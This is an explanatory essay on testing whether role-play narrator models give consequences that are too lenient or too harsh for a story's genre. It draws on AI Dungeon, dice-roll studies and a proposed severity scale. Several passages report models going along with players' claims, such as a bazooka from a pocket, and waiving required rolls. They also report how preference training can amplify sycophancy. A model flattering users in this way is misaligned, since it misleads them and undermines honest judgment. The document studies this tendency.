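# Testing whether role-play models are too lenient or too harsh for a story's genre

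## How a language model decides what happens in a role-play

In a role-playing game, the players make up a story together as they go. In tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons, each player speaks for one character, while a game master describes the world and tells the players the results of what their characters try to do. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do the game master's job in writing. The player types what a character does, the model writes what happens next, and they continue this way for as long as the player wants.

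The narrator is the person or model that determines what happens as a result of a player's action. A consequence is anything a character loses, suffers or gives up because of that action, and its severity is how much it harms the character and for how long. Losing a hat is a mild consequence, while losing a hand is a severe one because the harm is serious and permanent.

Players often complain that models narrate too leniently. A fair test of this would fix in advance how severe a consequence should be, given the genre and what the player has asked for, and then count the outcomes that are too lenient and those that are too harsh. Counting only how often characters get off lightly is not enough, because a light escape suits some stories and because a model can also be too harsh, for example by giving the hero of a bedtime story a crippling injury after a minor accident. No published benchmark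 appears to do all of this, though several do parts of it. What such a test can measure depends on where in a role-play the consequence comes from.

### One turn, from prompt to outcome

Suppose a player's character is a thief running from the city watch across the rooftops, and the player types "I jump to the next roof." In AI Dungeon, a text game that Latitude launched in 2019, the model receives this action along with other text that the software assembles every turn. Latitude's user guide, *Playing AI Dungeon*, lists the parts. The model first reads the system prompt, which contains its standing instructions. It then reads the plot essentials, notes on people and places, a summary of the story so far, some retrieved memories, the recent turns, an author's note and, near the end, the player's latest action. Latitude explains that the software usually rewrites the action by putting "You"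 in front and changing the first person to the second, so the model reads "You jump to the next roof."

A model can take in only so much text at once, so not all of this always fits. When the fixed parts would fill more than 70% of the space, the software keeps the latest action whole and cuts from the rest, giving the general instructions lower priority than the author's note and the plot essentials. If a player writes "this is a grim story and people die in it" at the end of long instructions, the model may never receive that sentence.

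*Skill Check* (Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2023) divides the basic exchange in a role-playing game into three moves: the game master narrates a situation, the player describes an action, and the game master judges whether the action is feasible and narrates the outcome. The last move can involve several decisions. If a thief tries to jump a gap between roofs, the game master decides whether anyone could make the jump, whether she does, and what happens to her if she falls. A model in an ordinary chat need not make these decisions separately. It writes its reply a word or so at a time, and the jump has failed once it has written that her fingers slid off the gutter.

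Góngora and colleagues tested three chatbots from 2023 on the feasibility part, with five cases each in Spanish and English. In one case, a player who could hardly move their arms pulled a bucket of water out of a backpack to fight a fire, and the chatbot let the water help. No chatbot passed more than one case in either language. Those models are long out of date, but the researchers also noticed that the chatbots kept changing the story to fit whatever the player had just typed, and the same behavior appears in later work.

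### Free narration and play under rules

In free narration, the model decides the outcome as it describes it. *Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) points out that the model asserts in prose what is now true of the world, and that a single prompt has it describe the scenery, voice every character and referee the rules. No separate record exists that could contradict it. *PAYADOR* (Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AI Dungeon in which a player reached for a bazooka and the game replied that the character carried only a pistol and a police badge. The player then claimed to take the bazooka from the right pocket of the bag, and the game allowed it. *PAYADOR* interprets this as a bias of language models toward satisfying what the player expects. The same bias could lead a model to soften consequences, for example by inventing a ledge to save a falling thief.

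In some systems, dice rather than the model determine some of the outcomes. Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch (2024), in *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth*, gave a model a function to call whenever a character tries something that might fail. Ordinary code rolls a six-sided die, compares the roll with a difficulty number and returns success or failure, and the model writes the scene to match. In versions without the function, the model sometimes made up the roll, and at other times the game stalled because nobody rolled the die. Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026), in *CriticaLLM*, use a 20-sided die to decide actions in combat but leave exploration to the model's narration, so the model would presumably decide whether a character survives a rooftop leap outside a fight.

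Stricter designs keep the state of the world as data. *RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that run games, represents each game as a set of numbers, such as a character's skill or another's trust, and events with conditions for starting and succeeding. Code can then check each round for changes the rules do not allow. In Huang and colleagues' system, the model proposes a change and software checks it against the rules before it takes effect. The prose around the data stays unchecked, however, and during one 24-turn session a character's missing finger moved from one hand to the other.

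A language model keeps a good deal of discretion even when a game has rules. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (Jørgensen, Tharmabalan et al., 2025) describes a game called ChatRPG. In its second version, the model injures a character by calling a tool that tracks health points, but the model itself rates the wound's severity as low, medium, high or extraordinary.

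The model may also decide whether an action needs a roll at all. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on this decision, using scenes written for a horror game. The prompt told each model to ask for a roll if and only if the action carried meaningful risk or difficulty. On average, the models skipped 9.26% of the rolls they should have required and asked for a roll in 0.08% of the cases that didn't need one. They failed 3.63% of the time when the player stated the action plainly, and 17.05% of the time when the player added a plausible-sounding reason why it would work (the bricks have rough edges, so the climb is easy).

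Chen and colleagues call this a systematic bias toward leniency, and it is one of the few results measured in both directions. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, though, because the cases that needed no roll were routine actions without any risk, and a model has little reason to ask for a roll when someone opens an unlocked drawer. Waiving a roll also removes the risk of failure before any consequence comes up, so the result concerns the chance of failure and doesn't show how severe a failure would have been.

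A test of severity should therefore score the model only on the choices left to it. If the thief lands safely because the die came up six, the landing doesn't show that the model is lenient.

### Why training may make narrators kind

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. Its developers then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. One common method uses human preferences, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into three parts. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is easier than scoring an answer out of ten. A second model, the reward model, learns from these picks to predict which answers people will like. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn more reward, while keeping it fairly close to where it started. According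 to the same textbook, this method can amplify the raters' biases.

Suppose raters read two continuations of the thief's failed rooftop leap. In one, she drops onto a balcony and bruises her knee. In the other, she breaks her leg in the alley and hears the watch coming. If more raters prefer the balcony version, the reward model may learn to give milder outcomes higher scores.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how such a lean grows. In the standard model of how raters compare answers, the difference between two answers' rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first to the second. Idealised training then multiplies the original probability of each answer *y* by e^(β·r(*y*)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r(*y*) is the answer's reward, and β sets how strongly training favours answers with higher rewards.

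In an invented example, the model writes the balcony and the broken leg equally often before training, and raters prefer the balcony 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1). With β at 1, the trained model also writes the balcony 60% of the time. With β at 5, the odds become 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to 1, so training amplifies the raters' slight preference until the model writes the balcony in 88% of replies. The effect is smaller if the original model almost always wrote the same outcome, since training then has little to reweight.

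By the same calculation, narrators would become harsher if raters preferred the broken leg. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, which they define as a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Their theorem covers any measurable behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether raters prefer broken legs. Raters can also be language models. The training data behind *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), which builds a reward model for stories, include preferences drawn from other language models' votes, so a bias toward certain endings could pass from one generation of models to the next.

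*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It compared four versions of one model, OLMo 32B, from before post-training to the end of it. Each version continued short stories from *The New Yorker*, and a classifier labelled the emotion of every sentence. Conflict made up about 20% of the human authors' sentences, compared with about 47% for the model before post-training and about 7.5% for the final version. Post-training therefore turned a model that wrote much more conflict than the human authors into one that wrote much less.

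Li and colleagues do not identify which data or rewards caused the shift. Conflict in a sentence also doesn't mean that a character faces consequences, since two characters can quarrel for a page and lose nothing. It is reasonable to suspect that post-training makes narrators lenient, but this remains unproven.

### What softening looks like

A narrator softens a consequence by reducing or removing a harm that the story had put at stake. Suppose the thief from the earlier example is in a grim story, the player has agreed to let characters die, and the thief has failed her leap four storeys up. The narrator can still spare her in at least four ways.

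The model can remove the danger by making the drop only a few feet, onto a flat terrace that nobody had mentioned. It can also add a rescuer, such as a stranger who grabs the character's wrist as she goes over. A rescue needs a closer look, because if the stranger wants payment, the model has moved the consequences to a later scene and may not have reduced them.

In another version, she falls and breaks her leg, but someone's potion heals it at once and she is running again a paragraph later. Severity depends on how long a loss lasts, so this outcome is mild even though the sentence about the broken leg sounds terrible. Anyone who rates only that sentence will overestimate the severity.

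The narrator can also end the scene before the fall, so that her foot slips and the next line opens in a tavern the following morning. This is the most awkward form to rate because the narrator hasn't given a consequence. If she is sitting in the tavern with her leg in a splint, the fall still had a severe outcome and the narrator only skipped describing it, but if nobody ever mentions the roof again, the narrator has let her avoid the consequences.

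None of these moves is a fault in itself. In a farce, the thief should land in a hay cart, and a narrator that had her break her neck instead would be far too harsh for the genre.

### Judging the outcome

A sizeable test produces more outcomes than people can comfortably read, so researchers often have a judge model, a language model that rates another model's text, do the rating. Yu and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4o rate how interesting each round's narration was on a scale from 1 to 5. The word "judge" can be confusing because it has a second use in this field. The "Judge LLM" in the system of Berlaimont and colleagues decides whether the rules and the story permit what the player typed, and does not rate the narrator's text.

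Judge models have a mixed record with fiction. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a judge's scores with human scores for the same human-written stories, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two raters order the stories identically and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.30 for only one of eleven qualities, elaboration, and was 0.01 for surprise. Huang and colleagues declined to report an effect from a small pilot of their own system because the judge's scores varied so much. Specialised training may help. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a small model, trained on readers' reviews, that came closer to human ratings of stories than GPT-4o did. It is probably easier to judge whether the thief broke her leg than whether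 a plot is surprising, but that is a guess until someone checks a judge's severity ratings against people's.

The ratings are meant to show whether a narrator is well calibrated, meaning that the severity it delivers matches the severity intended for the story. Forecasters use the word for probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if the things they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A narrator could meet either standard without meeting the other. For example, it might announce a 30% chance of falling and let the thief fall in 30 leaps out of 100, but have every fall end in a bruise when the story called for broken bones.

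Li and colleagues' work shows that how closely a model matches human writing depends heavily on which human writing it is compared with. They also had the model continue stories from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together marked about 41% of the human writing from *The New Yorker* and about 23% of that from StoryStar. The fully trained model fell roughly 21 points short of the *New Yorker* figure, or about half, but only about 6 points short of the StoryStar figure. A player who says that a role-play model is too mild is also comparing it with some standard, usually an unstated one.

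## Why leniency is not always bias

People who complain about mild narrators often reason that good stories need stakes, meaning that the characters can lose something they care about, and that language models avoid making characters lose anything. They conclude that a model damages the story whenever it lets a character off lightly. If they are right, a mild consequence is a defect in every story, so nobody needs to work out how severe a consequence should be in a particular one.

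### The case for harsher narrators

The strongest support for this argument is *Wayfarer-12B*, Latitude's model card (a developer's description of a model) for a narrator it trained to be dangerous. Latitude reports that AI Dungeon's players complained "over and over" that modern models were too nice and never let them fail or die. It argues that conflict, tension and death create real stakes, and that players must be able to fail and perhaps start over. Latitude believes models are too nice because post-training on human preferences has steered the vast majority of them away from darkness, violence and conflict.

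To make its training stories, Latitude had one language model narrate scenarios from AI Dungeon while another played the main character. Five types of player went through each scenario. Neither model could see the other's reasoning, so the player could surprise the narrator. Each playthrough ended when it reached 8,000 tokens (very roughly 6,000 words) or the main character died. Latitude then trained an existing model, Mistral's Nemo, in two stages, the second on an even mixture of these adventures and other role-play. Latitude describes the resulting model as pessimistic. Failure is frequent, and no character has plot armor, the protection that keeps a hero alive for the sake of the plot.

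Latitude also reports that players liked Wayfarer even more than it had expected. But it gives no figures for the complaints or the praise, and it had a product to promote. Players who find a game too easy may be more likely to write in than players who are content. The card is decent evidence that a good number of people wanted a harsher narrator, but it can't show how many did, or in which kinds of story. Latitude never claims that every mild outcome is a defect, and it later released a model for quiet stories.

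### Stakes without heavy losses

If "stakes" means injury and death, the premise that good stories need stakes is more plausible for dungeon adventures than for some other stories. Cozy games, such as the farming game *Stardew Valley*, are popular partly because little can go wrong in them. *Soft Horrors* (Waszkiewicz, 2024) draws on a definition by a group of game designers, who describe coziness as a fantasy of safety, abundance and softness. Safety means the absence of danger and risk, and designers usually provide it by leaving out threats, time limits and high penalties for mistakes. *Curled Up With a Good Game*, Daneels and Maes's survey of 277 people who play cozy games, likewise describes the games in terms of warmth, safety and comfort. A narrator that cripples someone in such a story takes away the safety the player wanted.

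Some gentle stories have high stakes. In *Spiritfarer*, one of Waszkiewicz's examples, the player ferries the dead, cooks for them and grants their last wishes before they cross over. The game is about grief, but the player can't fail in a way that stops progress. The losses come from the story's subject rather than as punishment for the player's mistakes.

Players of tabletop games noticed long ago that a game can have stakes even when a rescue is guaranteed. Henley and Kuhner (1997), in *Threefold model*, debated such cases on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Henley imagined a superhero game in which the city never blows up, because Superman will fly in at the last moment if the players fail. The players try to win without him, and if he turns up, they know they have lost. Anyone who scored only the harm to the heroes would call that loss mild. Other groups want even less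 risk. Hetland (1999), in *Johns FAQ, Part 1*, a guide to styles of role-playing, describes cheesy superhero plots in which the hero always beats the villain and the fun lies in seeing how.

Even a story that needs heavy losses doesn't need one every time somebody acts. Wayfarer's failures are supposed to be frequent, which still leaves room for success. 80 Level's *using coziness in game design* gives the example of *Dark Souls*, a punishing game whose pockets of coziness deepen the experience and offer relief from it. Krzywinska (2025) also treats coziness as a respite that harsher games can offer. If the thief from the rooftops reaches a friend's attic and sleeps there undisturbed, the story may still be just as grim. The need for stakes implies that some outcomes in some stories should be severe, not that every mild outcome is a defect.

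### Models that err in the other direction

There is better evidence for the premise that models avoid making characters lose anything. Chen and colleagues' results on skipped dice rolls and Li and colleagues' results on conflict both support it. But these results show only tendencies, and Wayfarer is an exception.

AI Dungeon's *AI Models and their Differences*, a help page for players choosing a narrator, includes advice for those who have the opposite problem and want to stop Wayfarer Small 2, the successor to Wayfarer, from introducing conflict. AI Dungeon recommends removing the words "dungeon master" from the instructions, since they lead the model to invent problems for the player to solve. Players can also add terms such as "slice of life", "E-rated" or "nonviolent". The page warns that even this doesn't always work, because the model was trained exclusively to be challenging.

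The same page explains how to tone down the dark themes of Harbinger, a larger model in the Wayfarer line, by writing "wholesome" or "slice-of-life" in the author's note. It also explains how to stop other characters in DeepSeek 3.1 from contradicting what the player says.

AI Dungeon also suggests several lines that players can add to the instructions if they find Hermes 3 405B too agreeable, including "bad things will happen to all characters". A model that followed this line literally would no longer be too lenient in a tragedy, but it would be too harsh in other genres.

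A question on a help page suggests that some players ran into the problem, but nothing here measures how common it is or how often the advice works. Still, it is hard to treat leniency as a property of language models in general when one company offers narrators with different tendencies and tells players how to counteract each one.

Training on people's preferences doesn't have to make a model lenient either. Latitude reports in *Harbinger-24B* that it refined the model of that name with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, using data on its own users' preferences. Latitude says this made the stories more coherent while preserving the model's "unforgiving essence". It publishes no test of this, but Shapira and colleagues' calculation would predict that the model stays harsh if people who choose a game full of monsters prefer harsh outcomes.

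Even if nearly all models tended toward leniency, that wouldn't make every mild outcome a mistake. A narrator that softens everything will still be right, if only by luck, whenever the story calls for a mild outcome. To expose the fault, a tester has to use a story that calls for a harsher one.

### A grue or a squirrel

Latitude's model cards give a small example of how much the right answer depends on the story. Each has a sample prompt that shows developers how to format their text, and in each the player's action is "You peer into the darkness." On the Wayfarer card, the reply is that a grue has eaten the player, and the game is over. A grue is a monster that eats people who wander in the dark in *Zork*, a text adventure from the late 1970s. On the card for *Hearthfire-24B*, Latitude's model for quiet stories, the player's eyes adjust and the player sees a small, startled squirrel.

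These samples aren't test results, so they don't show that Wayfarer kills every character who looks into a cave. The instructions above them also differ. Wayfarer's call the model a masterful storyteller and game master, while Hearthfire's only ask for immersive second-person narrative. The grue also appears word for word on the cards for Harbinger and Equinox, a model that Latitude presents as balanced, so the company has probably just reused an old joke.

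The grue and the squirrel are still useful as a pair of possible outcomes. If a player has asked for a parody of *Zork*, read two warnings about the dark and left the lantern at home, the grue is the right ending and a squirrel would be a letdown. But the grue would wreck the story for a player who asked for a calm evening in the woods and hears a rustle behind the log pile, so that player should get the squirrel. The input is the same five words in both cases, so the input alone can't determine which reply is too mild or too harsh.

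Hearthfire was built for the second player. Latitude describes it as comfortable with silence and promises that it won't force a goblin attack just because the conversation has lulled. According to AI Dungeon, a player can spend an hour running a fictional coffee shop. The model's card lists as limitations that it may be slow to give a player's actions dramatic consequences and that it keeps more of the warmth of the model Latitude started from. Wayfarer's card describes that kind of warmth as something to remove, but whether it is a limitation depends on what the player wants.

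### Bias as departure from a target

In this setting, bias is best defined as a systematic departure from a target. The target severity is how severe the consequence should be, given the genre, the risk the character took and what the player asked for. Subtracting it from the severity that the narrator delivers gives the signed error, which is negative when the outcome is too mild and positive when it is too severe. If the same narrator tells the same scene many times, then

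bias in that scene = average delivered severity − target severity.

Whether a consequence is mild depends only on its delivered severity, not on the story's target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that severity runs from 0 (no setback) to 6 (the worst), and that a broken leg counts as a 3. In a bedtime story with a target of 1, the broken leg is 2 points too severe. In a grim heist with a target of 5, it is 2 points too mild, even though a broken leg is not a mild injury. A muddy coat with a severity of 1 would be mild in both stories but an error only in the heist.

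An error has to be systematic to count as bias, because any narrator will sometimes misjudge an outcome. If the thief in the heist escapes with a bruise in one telling and dies in the next, with no tendency either way, the narrator is erratic rather than biased. A narrator that let the thief escape with a bruise in nineteen tellings out of twenty would be biased toward mercy. We can't tell from one transcript in which a hero escapes whether the narrator is erratic or biased.

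This definition of bias differs from a common use of the word. Latitude uses "positivity bias" to mean that language models tend to write positive things, without naming a standard for how positive they should be. The lenient bias that Chen and colleagues reported is closer to the definition here, because they counted departures from a stated rule.

Under this definition, a narrator can also be too harsh. Judged against each story's target, a narrator that answers every action in every story with the grue is far too harsh in the bedtime story and in most others. If mild outcomes were the only defects, that narrator would be flawless.

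### Whether a balanced model fits each story

*Equinox-31B* describes Latitude's attempt to build a narrator between too kind and too cruel. Latitude trained the model on a balanced blend of two collections, the dark adventures made for Wayfarer 2 and the slice-of-life writing made for Hearthfire. It states that the model "occupies a middle ground by design" and is equally suited to perilous dungeons and candlelit conversations.

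These two descriptions differ slightly. A narrator that adapts to both kinds of story would be harsh in the dungeon and gentle at the dinner. A narrator in the middle might be moderately severe in both, making the dungeon too safe and the dinner too dangerous. Training on a mixture could also produce a narrator that is harsh or gentle more or less at random. Over an even mix of grim and gentle stories, all three could have the same average severity, but only the first would suit each story.

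Latitude recommends Harbinger or Wayfarer 2 to people who want the grimmest stories, and Hearthfire to those who want pure atmosphere. This suggests that Equinox may blend the two and never reach either extreme, but it could also adapt fairly well while the specialized models do their one job better. Latitude publishes no severity ratings by type of story, so the question is open.

A model's training data alone can't show whether it is too lenient or too harsh. The model card for Latitude's *Wayfarer 2 12B* lists "sentiment-balanced" role-play transcripts among the model's three training ingredients, yet it also describes a pessimistic narrator that may kill any character. What a model learns from a mixture probably depends on the clues that go with each kind of outcome. If nearly all the deaths in the training stories happen in dungeons and nearly all the quiet talk happens in kitchens,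 the model may learn to judge severity by the setting. It would then seem well calibrated until someone asked for a bedtime story set in a dungeon or a murder story set in a kitchen.

A test can check whether a narrator follows the player's wishes by varying the severity the player wants separately from the setting. It would include frightening places where nothing bad should happen and comfortable places where something bad should. A narrator that follows the player's wishes would change its outcomes when those wishes change, even if the setting stays the same.

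### Genre as an excuse

One objection to defining bias against a target for each genre is that a model's defender can excuse any mild outcome by picking a genre that fits it. If a falling thief lands in a hay cart, the defender can call the story a caper, or a romance if a stranger catches her wrist. With enough genres to choose from, no model would ever count as too lenient.

The complaint is valid for explanations made after the fact. An example from Hetland's guide suggests settling the facts in advance. The players know their target is hiding in one of eight hotels and must search them one by one. A game master who cares most about drama may decide, for the sake of pace, that the target is in the second hotel they try. One who cares most about what would really happen chooses the hotel beforehand and lets the players search in any order, even if it takes all eight.

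Testers should write down the target severity before the model produces any text, as the stricter game master does with the hotel. A later section describes how to choose the target. If they have recorded a grim heist with a high target, nobody can relabel it a caper once the hay cart appears.

Some vagueness remains, since "dark fantasy" covers a range of outcomes and reasonable readers will disagree about where in that range a given fall belongs. A tolerance band around the target allows for this disagreement, but it must be narrow enough to exclude some outcomes. If everything from a bruise to death counts as fitting, the complaint is justified.

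### The logic of the world

Other critics would argue that genre shouldn't affect outcomes. If a character falls four storeys, these critics would have the narrator work out the injury from the height and the paving stones. Hetland's guide calls the tabletop version of this view simulationist. A fully simulationist game master settles events only by what would happen in the world of the game and won't fudge a result to save a character or a plot.

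The same view appears in coverage of a commercial game. GamesBeat's *Latitude launches AI adventure Voyage to kill the scripted RPG* describes a newer Latitude game in which a "World Engine" tracks health, belongings, places and long-term consequences. The article contrasts this engine, which it presents as an impartial game master, with the agreeable improvisation of most AI systems. It reads much like the company's pitch and includes no test of whether consequences last.

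The simulationist view suits players who ask for a world that runs on its own logic. For them, that logic should set the target, and a narrator that slips in a hay cart is biased toward mercy. Other players have different preferences about how to play, and Kuhner's cases in the Usenet debate show how far these can diverge. In one, the heroes have made an enemy who can capture them without a fight and wants to. A simulationist would have the enemy capture them. Someone who wants a fair game would give the heroes at least a slim chance to get away. Someone who wants drama would accept the capture as long as something interesting can follow.

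In another of her cases, the game master has planned an exciting sequel to the heroes' capture, but the heroes fight well and are about to escape. The only reason to send in more enemies is dramatic. Doing so would give the heroes a worse outcome than the world or the rules required, so attention to story can make a game master harsher as well as more lenient.

An invented world can also have its own natural laws, as Hetland's guide allows for simulationist worlds. In a slapstick world, people who fall off roofs get up with birds circling their heads, and a narrator that follows that world's logic will let them. The genre is already built into the world's laws, so following one doesn't conflict with following the other.

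Even a realistic world leaves a lot undecided. Mark Grundy, replying to Kuhner in the same debate, imagined a mugger who fires at a victim from point-blank range. The rules give a 60% chance of a hit, and the dice produce one. The game master then remembers that the light was poor, that the mugger was on drugs, that the victim was dodging and that somebody nearby might have stepped in. Grundy argued that a game master can always find a reason to reverse the result by looking more closely at the simulation. He thought the same was true of appeals to drama and to fair play. Genre is therefore not the only source of excuses, and anyone who appeals to the world's logic still needs to set a target first.

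In software with strict rules, someone decides how harsh a consequence should be before the model narrates it. If the engine takes 40 health points for a fall, the model can't soften that number. Testing whether 40 suits the story therefore means testing the whole game rather than the narrator.

### Comfort and surprise

People don't always know what they will enjoy, and a player who asked for a soothing story may be delighted when a storm takes the roof off. On this view, a narrator that sticks to the requested severity will be dull. The role-playing blog Rise Up Comus (2022) argues that a story needs some danger for players to feel its safety. In GamesIndustry.biz's *How to design for coziness...and kindness*, the designer Daniel Cook suggests that well-used darker elements can make a game cozier, citing the bonfire in *Dark Souls* as one example.

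Much of this is compatible with a low target, because a story can contain danger without harming the character. According to the report that 80 Level summarizes, danger can destroy coziness, but cold rain on a window can make a room cozier. The rain doesn't harm the person indoors. A surprise can be harmless too, and a long-lost sister at the door with a suitcase will change the story more than a sprained ankle would.

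Some games, which Waszkiewicz calls "dark cozy," go further and put the player in real danger. In *Cult of the Lamb*, the player fights through monster-filled dungeons and then goes home to tend a village. In *Dredge*, the player fishes by day from a quiet coastal town, and monsters come out at sea after dark. Waszkiewicz argues that such games can still count as cozy if they look cute and make up for the danger with places or times of day that are guaranteed to be safe. For a role-play in this style, the target should vary with place and time instead of staying low throughout. In a story like *Dredge*, it should be higher at sea at night than in the harbor, and a narrator that sinks the boat at the dock would be too harsh.

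A player's stated wish is better evidence of what they want than a guess about a hidden wish. Some players who ask for comfort would surely love a story in which their character suffers a crippling injury, but a narrator can't tell in advance who they are. Players can also change their request at any time, which is easier than undoing an hour of ruined story. Similarly, a player who asked for a grim tale might enjoy an unexpected rescue, but that wouldn't justify a narrator that rescues everyone.

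## What makes one consequence more severe than another

Testers need to tell which of two consequences is worse so they can set a target severity and check whether a narrator hit it. Severity depends mainly on how large the loss is, how long it lasts, whether anyone can undo it and who bears it.

Size and duration can rank two consequences differently, and a night of agony may or may not be worse than a slight limp that lasts for years. Researchers who measure the burden of disease combine the two by giving each state of health a weight for how bad it is, then multiplying that weight by the years a person spends in that state. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, had members of the Dutch public compare 210 states of health and used the results to give each a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (death). Severe neck pain has a weight of 0.279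 and mild neck pain 0.055, so one year of severe pain counts for about as much as five years of mild pain. Stories rarely give durations precise enough to multiply, so a tester can apply this method only roughly.

Reversibility differs from duration because a long-lasting loss may still be undone. A thief under a curse can spend a year looking for the cure, which gives the player something to work toward. If her brother dies and nobody in that world can raise the dead, the player can only decide how she lives with it.

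Severity also depends on which character is being considered. If a thief escapes over the rooftops and the watchman chasing her falls to his death, the outcome is as bad as possible for him but does her no harm. A narrator could kill bystanders in every scene without ever harming the hero. Testers therefore need to choose the character in advance, normally the one the player controls. Harm to other people then counts according to how much it affects that character, so the death of the thief's brother is a severe consequence for her, while the watchman's death may not be.

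### An illustrative scale

The scale below is an invented illustration, not a published instrument. It combines these considerations into seven levels, with examples from the thief's jump between two roofs.

| Severity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No loss | She lands safely |
| 1 | Passing embarrassment | She lands in a puddle and muddies her coat |
| 2 | A setback soon repaired | She drops her lockpicks, and a friend lends her a set that night |
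| 3 | A loss that takes several scenes to repair | She breaks a leg and has to hide while it heals |
| 4 | Serious lasting harm | The watch catches her, and she spends years in prison |
| 5 | Permanent loss | She loses a hand |
| 6 | The character's death | She dies in the fall |

The numbers only rank the levels. Death isn't twice as bad as a broken leg, and the step from 4 to 5 may be much larger than the step from 1 to 2. A signed error treats the steps as equal, which is convenient but only an approximation.

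To reach the upper levels, a permanent loss also has to involve something important in the character's life, such as a hand or a brother. A hat that blows into the river is gone for good, but it would be silly to rate that loss a 5.

### Gore, mood and other things that resemble severity

A gory consequence is not necessarily a severe one. Suppose a surgeon removes an arrowhead from the thief's leg on a kitchen table. The narrator describes every cut, but the thief is climbing again within days. A polite letter banishing her from the city forever would be more severe, though bloodless, because she would lose nearly everyone she knows. The British Board of Film Classification explains in its *Guide to Violence* that blood and injury affect a film's age rating, but that gore from a medical procedure may receive a lower rating than gore from violence.

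Mood can mislead a rater too. The BBFC judged that the darkly comic, anarchic tone of *The Suicide Squad* reduced the impact of its violence, even though one of its heroes, a humanoid shark, tears people apart. Those people still die, so the consequence for each of them is a 6 regardless of the film's tone. A narrator can also fill a page with rain and funeral bells while a thief walks home unharmed with the jewels. A model could learn to sound grim like this without ever making a character lose anything, and a judge that rated mood would not detect this.

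Hostile characters don't guarantee severe consequences either. In *Wonka*, a police chief dunks the hero's head in a fountain and then, by implication, hits him with a truncheon. The BBFC mentions no lasting injury and rated the film PG partly because the scene is played for laughs. A kindly magistrate who apologizes while sentencing the thief to life in prison does much more harm than the police chief.

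How often a character fails is separate from how severe the consequences are. A thief who fails to pick nine locks might lose only a minute each time, while a single failed leap can kill her. Wayfarer's frequent failures are therefore not necessarily severe.

The severity of a consequence depends on what actually happens, however much tension the story built about what might happen. *Once Upon a Time… in Hollywood* builds toward the murder of the actress Sharon Tate, but the killers enter the wrong house and die there, and Tate is unharmed. The BBFC still rated the film 18, for adults only, because it shows one of the heroes killing an attacker in brutal detail. A severe consequence can also come without any tension, as when a character dies in her sleep in the middle of a quiet chapter.

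*Have LEGO Products Become More Violent?* (Bartneck, Ser and colleagues, 2016) offers a precedent for rating these features separately. The study recruited 161 people to rate pages from LEGO catalogs. If a page seemed violent, raters answered separate questions about its atmosphere, how vividly it showed the violence, how serious the violent acts were and what consequences followed. The possible consequences were no harm, damage to property, three grades of injury, and death. The odds of harmful consequences rose by about 2.7% a year, but there was no clear trend in whether the violence was playful or meant to kill. A single question about violence would not have shown this difference. Role-play would need a broader set of consequences, though, because a ruined friendship is neither an injury nor damage to property.

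### Hard cases

In a familiar cartoon scene, an anvil flattens a coyote, who is fine in the next shot. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which rates video games in the United States, once defined "cartoon violence" as violence that leaves the character unharmed, according to Game Developer's *ESRB adds four new content descriptors to game ratings*. Parents interviewed for *Portrayals of Pain in Children's Popular Media* likewise described pain in children's shows as comic, fleeting and without consequences. The anvil therefore rates a 0, or a 1 if the coyote looks foolish. But if the bird he was chasing escapes while he is flattened, he has also lost a meal, which could make it a 2.

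A lost friendship in a cozy village involves no violence, and its severity depends on whether the friends can repair it. A quarrel that ends with an apology the next morning rates a 2, and one that takes several awkward visits to mend rates a 3. If the villager's closest friend leaves and never speaks to her again, the loss is permanent and rates a 5, the same as the thief's loss of a hand. A person can live well with one hand and still miss a friend every day, though some readers will find the equal rating absurd.

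When a game reverses a death, the rating depends on what the character has lost once she is alive again. If the rules return a thief to her last campfire with a few coins missing, her death is a 1 or a 2. If her friends spend half the story finding a way to revive her, it is at least a 3. If the player deletes the turn and asks for another, the narrator's original outcome is still a 6, because the player reversed the death from outside the story. Testers should decide in advance how many turns a rater reads after the outcome, since otherwise only some raters would count a resurrection that happens ten turns later.

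A quick death and a long captivity are harder to compare. On the illustrative scale, death is a 6 and years in prison are a 4, but many people think some lives are worse than death. In *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, more than half of the respondents could think of a state of health so bad that they would rather die immediately. Most of them described a vegetative state or severe brain damage.

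Ranking death as the most severe consequence is therefore a convention. It makes sense in role-play because death usually ends the character's part in the story, whereas a prisoner can still plan an escape. That reason doesn't apply if the thief faces forty years of torture with no hope of getting out, so a tester could fairly rate that outcome a 6 as well.

### Absolute and relative severity

Severity can be absolute, so that a given loss gets the same rating in every story, or relative to how much is at stake in the story. In the relative sense, losing a friend could be the worst thing that happens in a cozy village story but a minor event in a story about a siege.

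Severity is used in both a relative and an absolute sense. The ESRB applies its content descriptors relative to a game's age category, according to its *Ratings Guide*, so "mild violence" may mean different things on a game for children and on one for teenagers. Burden of disease research uses the absolute sense because its weights have to allow comparisons between very different illnesses.

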